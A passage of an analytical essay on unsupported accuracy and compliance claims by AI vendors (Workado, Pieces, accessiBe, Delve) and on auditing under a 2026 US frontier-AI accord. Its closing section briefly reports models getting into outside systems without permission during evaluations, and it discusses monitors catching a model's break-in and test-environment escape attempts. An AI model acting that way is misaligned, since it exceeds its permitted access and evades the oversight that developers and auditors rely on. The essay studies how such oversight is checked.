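| Estimated from the students' figures for research abstracts | 100 | 30 | 77% |

If the detector were right 53% of the time on both kinds of text, as the FTC's announcement might suggest, 423 of the 476 texts it flagged as AI-written would be human-written. The third row uses the complaint's figures, assuming that both come from one test in which half of the texts were AI-written. Overall accuracy is then the average of the rates for the two kinds of text, so the model must have classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly (twice 74.5, minus 53.2). On that estimate, 38 of the 91 texts it flagged would be human-written, and it would miss 47 AI-written texts.

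Missed AI text and false alarms both mattered to Workado's customers. The company mainly addressed marketers who wanted to know whether their own AI-assisted copy would pass as human, and a detector that misses nearly half of AI writing falsely reassures them. It also told them that professors might give a text a lower grade if it was "AI detected". For students, the greater risk is a false alarm, which could lead to an accusation of cheating.

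The last row shows that a true accuracy figure can also mislead. On research abstracts, the students' figures imply that the model missed about 0.3% of AI-written texts but flagged about 3.3% of human-written ones. The overall accuracy of 98.2% does not show this difference. If one text in ten were AI-written, nearly a quarter of the texts the model flagged would be human-written, even on the kind of writing it was trained to judge.

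A seller can also raise an accuracy figure by changing the mix of human and AI texts in the test. The detector in the third row is right 74.5% of the time when half the texts are AI-written, but about 91.5% of the time on the editor's pile, where only a tenth are. A program that labeled every text human would score 90% on the same pile. Buyers should therefore ask what share of AI texts the detector catches and what share of human texts it wrongly flags, both measured on the kind of writing they plan to check.

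### The order against Workado

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order. The order, dated 21 August 2025, lasts for 20 years and requires no payment. It bars Workado from making any claim about how well its products detect AI-generated text or images unless the company already has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC applied the same principle to IntelliVision.

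The order's record-keeping terms address what went wrong in this case by requiring Workado to document where its test data came from, how it avoided overlap with the training data, and why the test data suits the way customers will use the product. Workado must also email its subscribers a notice that includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

Two advocacy groups, EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The agency declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits that requirement, although one clause still refers to a provision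 on public statements. So the FTC can inspect Workado's evidence, but customers have no right to see it.

Evidence about a detector also goes out of date quickly, because people switch to new AI models. A newer test, *Detection of AI-generated Content in Scientific Abstracts* by Estevanell-Valladares, Picazo-Izquierdo and Mitkov, paired abstracts of works published before 2021, when few people could have used AI to write them, with versions written by GPT-4.1. Without any training examples, general-purpose language models did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. The test covered methods rather than commercial products, so it is not evidence against any vendor, but a company whose detector simply asks a chatbot whether AI wrote a text would need strong evidence that it works.

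### The rates Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, based in the Dallas area, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. In August 2023 the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries, for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It said it guaranteed a low rate by contract. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, expected the rate to fall below one error in a million summaries. The announcement did not define "severe" or disclose how many summaries anyone had checked or who had checked them.

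Later advertisements gave much lower rates. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports a claimed "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* gives the claimed error rate as less than 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

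The 2023 rate allowed for up to 1,000 severe errors in a million summaries, a hundred times as many as the ten allowed for by the later rate. The 2023 announcement also gave the rate as "<.001" with no percentage sign. That is correct as a fraction, but a hospital manager who read it as a percentage would have thought the software a hundred times safer than Pieces was claiming. The software may have improved a hundredfold by the time of the later advertisements, but Pieces would have needed far more evidence to show it.

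### The Texas settlement

On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Pieces over allegations that the company had made false and misleading statements about its products' accuracy (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The state's investigators concluded that the advertised error rates "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals". They published no error rate of their own, so the allegation remains unproven.

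Pieces paid no penalty. The agreement lasts five years, and according to Pieces the state can end it after one year if the company asks. As The HIPAA Journal reports, Pieces must do the following:

- define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure
- avoid misrepresenting how accurate its products are
- give customers documentation on the data and models behind the products, their intended uses, and their known or reasonably knowable risks.

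Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, which Pieces says does not mention the safety of its products. It also said that its rates came from an "independently developed" system for classifying errors by severity, and that the industry had no standard system.

Because there is no standard, it would be unfair to accuse Pieces of using the wrong definition. But Pieces has good reason to publish its definition, since customers cannot look it up anywhere else. "Independently developed" could mean that outsiders devised the system or that Pieces devised it alone.

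Workado's settlement requires it to have good evidence but not to show that evidence to customers. Pieces must explain its measurements to customers, but its settlement did not require it to commission new ones. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and used its software in a new product, SmarterNotes (Dallas Innovates, *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*). Pieces' old figures may not apply to SmarterNotes, so a hospital considering the product should ask for figures specific to it.

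### How many summaries someone must check

A rate of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose a summary has a probability *p* of containing a severe error, and reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find none. If the errors are independent of each other, the probability of that result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is, by convention, the one that would produce it 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

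*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To support its 2023 claim of an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed about 3,000 checks without a severe error. The later claim would have required about 300,000 such checks, or about 474,000 checks if reviewers had found one severe error.

Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports on a 2024 study in which a clinician needed 92 minutes to check one AI-written summary. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take one person 4,600 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work, and the 300,000 checks would take about 230 years. Summaries of short hospital stays would be quicker to check, but even at ten minutes each, the 300,000 checks would take one person 25 years.

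In the 2023 announcement, a doctor at one of Pieces's hospitals mentioned how rarely clinicians edited its summaries. Rare edits don't confirm that the summaries are correct, because clinicians use them to avoid reading the whole record. Unless they compare the two, they may not notice that a summary has left out an allergy or invented a diagnosis. Pieces could therefore be wrong to count daily reading by doctors and nurses as millions of checks, although their feedback is useful, since a product they constantly had to correct would clearly be bad.

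The checks also need to be independent. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 per patient, and software that misreads a patient's history in one summary may repeat the mistake in later ones. If so, checking 14 summaries for one patient gives much less information than checking one summary for each of 14 patients. A sample from a single hospital or ward has the same weakness.

Independent studies are rarely large enough to verify error rates this low. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors used AI-written text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. Even if all 100 had been free of errors, the true error rate could have been as high as 3%, which is 3,000 times the severe error rate of 1 in 100,000 that Pieces advertised. A trial of that size can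 show whether doctors find a tool useful and whether errors are common, but it cannot confirm that severe errors are as rare as Pieces claimed.

### When another model does the checking

Another AI model could check the 300,000 summaries, but if it catches only a fraction *s* of severe errors, a clean result supports a weaker conclusion. The upper bound on the severe error rate becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), where *n* is the number of summaries checked. If the model catches half of the errors, the same bound requires 600,000 summaries instead of 300,000.

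The vendor also has to measure *s*, which requires people to find severe errors that the checker missed. Planting errors in a test set is easier, but a checker that finds planted errors may be worse at finding natural ones. If the checker and the writer have the same weaknesses, perhaps because they come from the same developer, *s* could be close to zero for the errors the writer tends to make. Goodfire's use of Gemini for both training labels and grading had a similar problem.

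False alarms are the other difficulty. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, 300,000 summaries would contain about three severe errors. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of good summaries would add about 3,000 false alarms to those three, and clinicians would have to review them all. In the study that Clinical Trials Arena describes, an AI checker reported too many errors.

Tortus, a British company whose software writes up medical consultations, has published results from checking of this kind. According to Tortus' *Hardening The Shell*, its system found hallucinations in more than 150,000 consultations and removed every unsupported claim in 81% of them. That figure may well be right, but nobody outside the company appears to have tested it. It covers only the consultations in which the system detected a problem. If the system missed as many affected consultations as it found, it fully corrected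 about 40% of the total. Tortus could estimate how many it missed by having clinicians read a random sample of the notes its system passed as clean.

### Who decides what is severe

Grading errors by severity is sensible, because a hospital would reasonably accept several trivial mistakes to avoid one wrong dose. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a note that wrongly records a patient's wife as vomiting, which probably would not affect the patient's care. He argues that a system that hallucinates more can still be better if fewer of its hallucinations do harm.

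The definition of an error can change the published rate more than any improvement to the software. Suppose 100,000 summaries contain 2,000 hallucinations, no more than one in each. Half of them could affect diagnosis or treatment, and only one could plausibly kill the patient. The seller could accurately advertise a hallucination rate of 2%, a "major" rate of 1% or a "critical" rate of 0.001%.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, an evaluation at a Japanese hospital, found 19 hallucinations and graded them by whether they affected diagnosis or patient management. Ten were major, including five of the six that the software had made up entirely. The sample is far too small to estimate how often other products make major errors, but it shows that a large share of errors can count as serious under a published definition that the seller did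 not write. A seller that reports only severe errors should therefore also publish the total, and should fix its definition of a severe error before grading starts.

A hallucination rate also usually leaves out omissions. The Japanese evaluation found one omission, which it graded as major but did not count among the 19 hallucinations. In the trial that epocrates describes, missing details were the main remaining concern. A summary that omits a patient's blood thinner may contain no false statement, so a vendor could reduce its hallucination rate by making its software write less, which might make the summaries more dangerous.

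## Software that promises compliance at accessiBe and Delve

Workado and Pieces advertised how often their software was right. accessiBe and Delve went further and advertised that their software would make customers comply with outside standards. accessiBe promised compliance with guidelines for making websites usable by disabled people, and Delve promised compliance mainly with data security standards. The FTC challenged accessiBe's claims and reached a settlement in 2025. The accusations against Delve are more serious, but they come from an anonymous former client and leaked documents and remain unproven.

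### What the web guidelines require

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of criteria that a page either meets or fails. An image needs a text alternative that serves the same purpose, which a screen reader can read aloud to blind visitors. Ordinary text needs a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, videos need captions, and visitors must be able to use the page without a mouse. Version 2.1 has 50 criteria at AA, the level most organisations aim for.

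A page conforms only if it meets all 50 criteria, so "compliant" is a demanding claim. Suppose software satisfied each criterion on 98% of pages, and failures were independent. Only about 36% of pages (0.98⁵⁰) would meet every criterion. The vendor could truthfully report a 98% success rate while nearly two-thirds of pages failed to conform.

American businesses care about WCAG because disabled people can sue them under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), and settlements often use the guidelines as the standard. accessiBe, based in New York, marketed its product to businesses worried about these lawsuits. In an advertisement reproduced by the FTC, the company calls it "The #1 Web Accessibility Solution for WCAG & ADA Compliance".

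### What an overlay can and cannot change

The product, accessWidget, is an overlay, a script that website owners add to their pages. A visitor's browser loads the page as usual, and the script then alters the browser's copy. The script can easily fix some faults, for example by enlarging text, darkening pale grey letters, stopping an animation or outlining the button that a keyboard user has reached.

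Fixing other faults requires information that the page does not contain. A shop might show three photographs of a shoe, which customers click to choose red, blue or black. Image-recognition software may label all three "a shoe", which is accurate but doesn't help a blind customer order the blue one. A box marked "Date" could be for a date of birth or a delivery date. The text alternative for a chart has to give the figures, not just the words "bar chart". An overlay also can't usually alter a linked PDF or a video player that belongs to another site.

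AI has become much better at describing images, so a current overlay may guess correctly more often than one from a few years ago, but it still has to guess at things the site's owner knows.

### "Any website"

accessiBe promised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year. In its complaint, announced in January 2025, the FTC alleged that accessWidget did not make all customers' websites compliant, and that the claims were therefore false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The failures it listed involved basic parts of a page, including menus, headings, tables, images and recordings. Headings may sound trivial, but blind visitors use them to jump around a page in the way that sighted visitors skim it.

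accessiBe had said the product could make "any website" compliant, and one website with one unusable menu is enough to refute that. Evidence in favour would be very hard to assemble. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, a test of 300 randomly chosen sites that found no failures would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1%. Owners also keep changing their sites, so a page that complies today may not comply after the next edit.

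People who work on accessibility had doubted overlays for years. In a 2021 survey by WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, 67% of practitioners rated such tools as not very or not at all effective, as did 72% of those with disabilities. The survey is weaker evidence than a test of accessWidget would be, because it measured opinions about overlays in general and many of the respondents earn their living from the manual work that overlays claim to replace. However, the respondents with disabilities may have had to use such tools themselves.

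A site owner could test an overlay without waiting for a regulator by asking someone who uses a screen reader every day to buy something from the site, first with the overlay off and then with it on. The attempt with the overlay off is needed because any overlay would look good on a site that was already easy to use.

### Reviews made to look independent

A small shop owner who can see the screen and use a mouse will notice almost no difference after installing an overlay, and is likely to look for a review rather than test it. The FTC alleged that accessiBe formatted articles on other websites to look like impartial opinions and did not disclose its ties to the supposedly objective reviewers.

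Under US advertising law, such a tie is a material connection. It might be a payment, a free product or a job, and the seller must disclose it if readers would not expect it and it could affect how much they trust the praise. Even if every sentence in a paid review is accurate, the review still deceives readers about who is speaking, so the shop owner thinks two sources agree about the product when there is only one.

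The FTC's final order prohibits accessiBe from misrepresenting articles about its automated products as independent opinions, or an endorser as an ordinary user. It also prohibits the company from misrepresenting an endorser as an independent organisation that provides objective information. A similar ban would matter to any vendor considering setting up its own certifying body. accessiBe must also clearly disclose any "unexpected material connection" between an endorser and its automated products.

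For 20 years, the order bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. This was a consent order like IntelliVision's, except that accessiBe had to pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds. The commissioners accepted the settlement 5–0 and later made it final 3–0. The order allows accessiBe to keep selling accessWidget and does not require it to improve the product.

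### How an accountant should produce a SOC 2 report

A company that stores other businesses' data often has to show them that the data is safe. In the United States, it usually does so with a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant reports on the company's controls over data security and related matters. A control is a safeguard, such as daily backups or background checks on new employees.

The company sets up its controls and gathers evidence that they exist. A separate accounting firm then decides how to test each control, examines the evidence, records the results and signs an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. The accountant must be independent, because a firm that set up the controls would be judging its own work.

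Delve, founded in 2023 by MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, sold software that helped companies prepare for SOC 2 audits. It also covered ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and American and European privacy laws. Delve used AI as its selling point, promising that AI agents would collect evidence and write reports so that customers could become compliant in days instead of months. Even if the AI had worked perfectly, the resulting report would have been about data security. A SOC 2 audit doesn't test AI models, so the report is not evidence that a company's AI is fair or safe.

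Delve went through Y Combinator, a well-known programme for start-ups, raised $32 million from investors in July 2025 and reached a valuation of $300 million.

### The former client's account

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to warn them that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft audit reports had been open to the public. The sender also called the reports fraudulent. A person at one of those clients compared notes with people at others, which led to a long article published under a pseudonym in *Delve* in March 2026 (DeepDelver, 2026). DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without real checks.

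By this account, Delve's sales staff said compliance would take ten hours of work. They first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, and the lower price included ISO 27001 and a penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break in). The work took about four hours plus two for each employee, or ten hours for a company with three employees. Much of it was accepting forms that Delve had already filled in. When the client later did the same work properly, it took more than 200 hours.

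DeepDelver's central complaint is about who wrote which part of the report.

| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | What DeepDelver reports about the leaked drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The auditor | Already written, with the same conclusion for every client |
| Management's assertion | The company, often from a template | Standard text awaiting a signature |
| Description of the system | The company | Mostly standard text, with gaps for a short company description and two diagrams |
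| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls, and the auditor writes the tests and results | Already written, and identical in all 259 Type II drafts |

### How strong the documents are

DeepDelver ran a text search on the 494 SOC 2 drafts in the leak and found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. This finding is narrower than the most quoted claim about the leak, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The repeated sentences show that the drafts came from a common template, but using a template to describe a company's security is compatible with an honest audit. DeepDelver acknowledges that some competing products also help to write that description.

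The drafts that clients had not yet completed are better evidence. Some lacked a company description, a diagram and a signature, but already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion. For others, somebody had typed nonsense such as "sdf" into the spreadsheet instead of a company's details, and the same letters appeared in the draft, which suggests that software had generated it from the spreadsheet.

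All 259 Type II drafts also state that the client reported no security incidents, made no significant changes among key staff and lost no customers during the period, so the auditor could not test the related controls. If each client independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers throughout the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. The sentence about security incidents is missing the same word in every draft. The result stated for the cybersecurity insurance control is about incidents and doesn't mention insurance.

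DeepDelver compares the draft and final reports for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, and the only change in each was the auditor's digital signature. It says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. The audit firm may have innocently filled in the results it expected, planning to test the controls afterwards and correct the draft wherever a client failed, but then at least some final reports should differ from their drafts. Two published comparisons out of hundreds are a small sample, though anyone with the leaked drafts and a client's final report can add another.

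The audit firms' working papers would settle the matter, since they should show what evidence each firm examined, when, and what it concluded. No firm appears to have published any. Without them, the drafts are strong evidence that somebody wrote conclusions too early, but weaker evidence that nobody tested the controls afterwards. DeepDelver also alleges that particular Delve employees knew of a fraud, and the drafts are even weaker evidence of that.

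The evidence for some of the article's other claims is weaker. DeepDelver infers from office addresses and company registers that firms presented as American were Indian "certification mills". Where an accountant's staff work is a poor guide to the quality of an audit, though it would matter if Delve had told customers that its auditors were based in the US. Delve's clients also did not all get the same treatment. DeepDelver writes that the report for Lovable, a well-known AI company, came from an audit firm whose tests were specific to Lovable.

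Some of the evidence does not depend on the leak. Delve hosts "trust pages" where clients publicly list their security measures. DeepDelver compared 322 pages that covered only SOC 2 and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them. A standard list could be legitimate. The more damaging allegation is that a new client's page showed every control as complete before the client had done any work, and that some controls stayed on the page even though the client never implemented them. Delve has since redesigned the pages, but DeepDelver says this did not solve the problem.

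### Delve's answers

Delve denies faking anything. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company only helps customers prepare, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve argues that similar wording is to be expected because most compliance software uses a fixed set of controls drawn from accepted standards, and the templates come from the auditors.

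This is a good answer to the complaint about repeated sentences, but it does not address the conclusions. Delve says that customers receive a draft report to edit and that the auditors "next" test the controls. If the draft already contained test results, as the leaked ones did, then the results came before the tests. Having an auditor write the template would not change this, since an auditor can't know the result of a test that nobody has run.

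After the December email, Delve also claimed that "no two audit reports are the same". This would be literally true even if the reports differed only in the client's name, description and diagrams, but customers would have understood it to mean that an auditor had examined each company individually.

Delve says its board minutes, policies and risk assessments are starting points that customers must review and change. The board minutes template that DeepDelver reproduces partly supports this. It reads like an agenda, with blanks for the date and action items, and a company that had held a meeting could reasonably use it. DeepDelver's company submitted it without having held a meeting. Delve may have encouraged this, as DeepDelver alleges, but the company knew the minutes were false.

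The two sides also count integrations differently. DeepDelver found 14 that log in to another service and collect evidence from it, and more than 100 that were only forms for uploading screenshots. Delve counts more than 120 "automated integrations and subservices". A buyer could resolve this by asking how many of those collect evidence without anyone uploading a file.

Delve's tone changed within weeks. It offered every customer a free new audit and penetration test, while repeating its denial. Then Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He wrote that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had stopped "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". A company whose customers are panicking might take these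 steps whether or not the accusations were true, so they are not an admission. They do cast some doubt on the earlier assurance that the auditors were established and independent, and Kaushik did not explain what the automation had been doing.

In the same statement, he argued that the source was a malicious attacker, not a whistleblower. Delve believes somebody bought its product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. It published a screenshot that it says shows the attacker copying the audit spreadsheet. According to an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik had told clients in December that "human error" had left the document open to the public. Both accounts could be true, since an attacker can copy a file that someone else exposed by mistake.

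If Delve is right, readers should be more suspicious of the article's selection of screenshots and its claims about private conversations. They have less reason to doubt the draft audit reports, which could be genuine even if they were stolen. Kaushik confirmed in a December email that the spreadsheet contained links to draft reports, and Delve has publicly complained of data "taken out of context" without identifying a forged draft.

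### Y Combinator, customers and a lawsuit

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Y Combinator may have had information that others lack, or may only have wanted distance from a scandal, so its decision is poor evidence for or against the fraud accusations. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x said they were moving to competitors.

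Delve's clients had to explain themselves to their own customers. One client, Scape, published a statement the day after it learned of the article. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) says that Scape's security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be true. The scandal tended to obscure the fact that a company with a worthless compliance report can still be secure, though the report gives outsiders no evidence that it is.

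Delve also became a defendant in a lawsuit about a data breach. In March 2026, attackers stole the publishing credentials for LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package, and released two versions that harvested passwords and keys. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, was among the thousands affected, and contractors whose personal data it held began to sue. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes five suits filed in the first week of April. One, in a federal court in Texas, names Delve, Mercor and the company behind LiteLLM. That company had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve and displayed them to users.

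The complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. That is the number of SOC 2 drafts in the leak, so the allegation probably repeats DeepDelver's and should not count as separate confirmation. The plaintiffs would also have to connect the reports to LiteLLM's security, LiteLLM's security to the theft of the credentials, and the theft to Mercor's loss of their data. Mercor was not a Delve customer. LiteLLM dropped Delve after the breach and said it would get certified again through a competitor, which the complaint treats as a tacit admission that the first certificates were inadequate. A company in LiteLLM's position would probably have done the same if it had only feared that its customers no longer trusted the certificates.

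No defendant had been found liable when ComplianceHub.Wiki described the suits, and no regulator appears to have announced findings about Delve or the audit firms. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body whose standards govern SOC 2 reports, says firms in its peer review programme undergo a review once every three years. A firm that signed a few hundred reports a year could therefore issue many before a reviewer looked at its work.

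### Who could have noticed

accessiBe's failures were on public web pages. Anyone with a screen reader could find them, and blind visitors met them whether they were looking or not. What these visitors lacked was influence, since they were not the ones paying $490 a year. The company could keep selling to owners who saw nothing wrong until the FTC, which did not need to be a customer, compared the advertising with the guidelines.

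The signs at Delve were almost invisible to any single client, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a client normally sees only its own. A statement that no customers left in the past three months is unremarkable in one report but absurd when it appears in 259. An audit firm or Delve itself could have compared the reports, but neither had a commercial reason to publicise what it found. A leak let outsiders compare them, but this was a bad way to check an auditor's work because it also exposed confidential diagrams and signatures belonging to clients who had done nothing wrong.

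Customers of accessiBe and Delve had similar incentives. A site owner buys an overlay largely to avoid being sued, and a start-up buys a SOC 2 report because a larger company will not sign a contract without one. ComplianceHub.Wiki points out that the larger company, not the start-up, relies on the report's accuracy. But DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies ticked a box without opening the report, so a report that neither company had read could satisfy both.

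Some clients who did look had reason to keep quiet. DeepDelver describes Delve's software answering a prospective customer's security questionnaire by citing measures the client did not have. The client noticed but wanted the contract, so "we kept our mouths shut," the article says. This caused trouble only when stricter customers asked for the penetration test report, which did not exist, and the client lost several deals.

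*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally exposed. A company that told a hospital it had tested its defences is responsible for that statement, even if software wrote it. Similarly, a blind customer can still sue a site owner who uses an overlay, and having believed a review will be of little help to the owner.

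## The 2026 US commitments on outside auditors for AI companies

In September 2026 six AI companies promised to have outside auditors assess their safety controls. Nobody has yet written rules for those auditors on who may sign a report, what to examine and which ties to the client are acceptable. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports work under professional standards that cover all three, and DeepDelver could compare Delve's draft reports with those standards.

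### What the companies signed

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) It covers frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

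1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical threats, and that stop the models from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
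4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The promise about hacking was clearly a response to incidents that AI companies had disclosed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

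The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it might "make sense" to turn it into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling it only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks crediting the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

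The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

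The two documents also describe the auditor's job differently. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls worked. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors a company's models every day is part of that company's controls, so it would be judging its own work if it also assessed those controls. The difference may just be loose drafting, but the contracts will have to specify the auditor's job.

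### What is still undecided

| Question | What the companies have agreed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be the auditor? | Someone independent and external | Qualifications, the meaning of "independent", and the treatment of conflicts of interest |
| What does the auditor examine? | Whether the controls work as intended | Which models, how much access, and how well a control must work |
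| What is published? | A timetable for technical controls | Whether anyone outside the company sees the auditor's findings |
| What happens after a bad result? | The board committee makes sure the company fixes the problem | How quickly, whether a release has to wait, and any penalty |

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that because the accord leaves "independent" undefined, two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her criticism is correct, though she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, which would favour established firms like hers. Schellman also issued Anthropic a certificate for its AI management in January 2025, so a definition of independence might decide whether the firm could audit one of the six developers.

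"Operating as intended" has the same weakness as ORCAA's finding that HireVue's assessments worked "as advertised", because the company decides what it intends. If it designs a monitor to catch half of its model's attempts to break into other systems, and the monitor catches half, the control is operating as intended.

The signatories also said the four layers would give customers and the public confidence, but they named only the board committee as a reader of the auditor's reports. A company could announce that it had passed an independent audit and keep the report private. Outsiders would then know less than they did about HireVue, whose auditor's report they could read.

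Breaking the promise could have legal consequences if a developer falsely told customers that an outside auditor had approved its safeguards. The FTC has for decades brought cases against companies that broke voluntary privacy promises, and Section 5 would apply here in the same way. But a developer that honestly described a weak audit would not be deceiving anyone. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates, so he should know exactly what the companies promised.

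An industry body might eventually fill the gaps. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported in mid-September that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the securities industry funds and which can fine or expel American brokers. A body with similar powers could choose auditors and punish failures. So far the signatories of the accord have agreed only to meet regularly and work on standards.

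### What would make an audit informative

Outsiders learn more from an audit if someone sets the criteria beforehand. For example, a company's monitor might catch 176 of the 200 attacks an auditor stages, or 88%. The company has failed if it had committed to 95%. But if nobody had set a figure, the company can call the monitor effective, and outsiders will find that claim hard to dispute.

The criteria also have to define what counts as an attack. Otherwise the company could argue afterwards that 20 of the 24 missed attacks were unrealistic, and report that it caught 176 out of 180, or 98%. The December timetable makes this a practical problem, because companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can use that month to learn how the company works, but should not spend it writing the standards it will later apply.

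The auditor also needs to be free to publish. The Northeastern University team that audited pymetrics had a contract that let it publish its findings after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. AI developers have a better reason for secrecy than a recruiting company does, since details of a flaw in their safeguards could help an attacker. But an auditor could withhold those details and still publish the criteria, the models it examined, the number of serious problems and whether the company had fixed them. The contract should let someone other than the company decide what is too dangerous to publish.

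An auditor's payment shouldn't depend on the result of the audit. That is easy to arrange, and Warden already says this of its own fees. It is harder to remove the pressure to get the contract renewed. An auditor that specialises in frontier models has very few possible clients, and losing one over a harsh report could cost it years of income. Companies could reduce this pressure by appointing an auditor for a fixed term and giving up the right to dismiss it early, or by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors, but they have announced neither.

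Desai adds that auditors should disclose their commercial ties before starting work and submit that work to independent review. She also points out that attacking a model and examining a company's procedures take different skills. Under the accord, a company can use either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", so it could hire whichever is less likely to find its weaknesses.

Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. One response is to repeat the tests, as in a new service that Desai describes from the AICPA and a company called AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The accord does not specify how often an auditor must return.

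### Outputs, records and the model itself

The auditor's access limits what it can find. An auditor with access only to outputs can send requests to a model and read the replies, as any customer can. One harmful reply is enough to show that a safeguard fails, but this testing is much less useful for showing that a safeguard works.

Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment once in every 100,000 tasks. An auditor who runs 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. If the developer runs a million tasks a day, the model will make about ten attempts a day, and the auditor could find them in the developer's records, provided the developer's software logged them.

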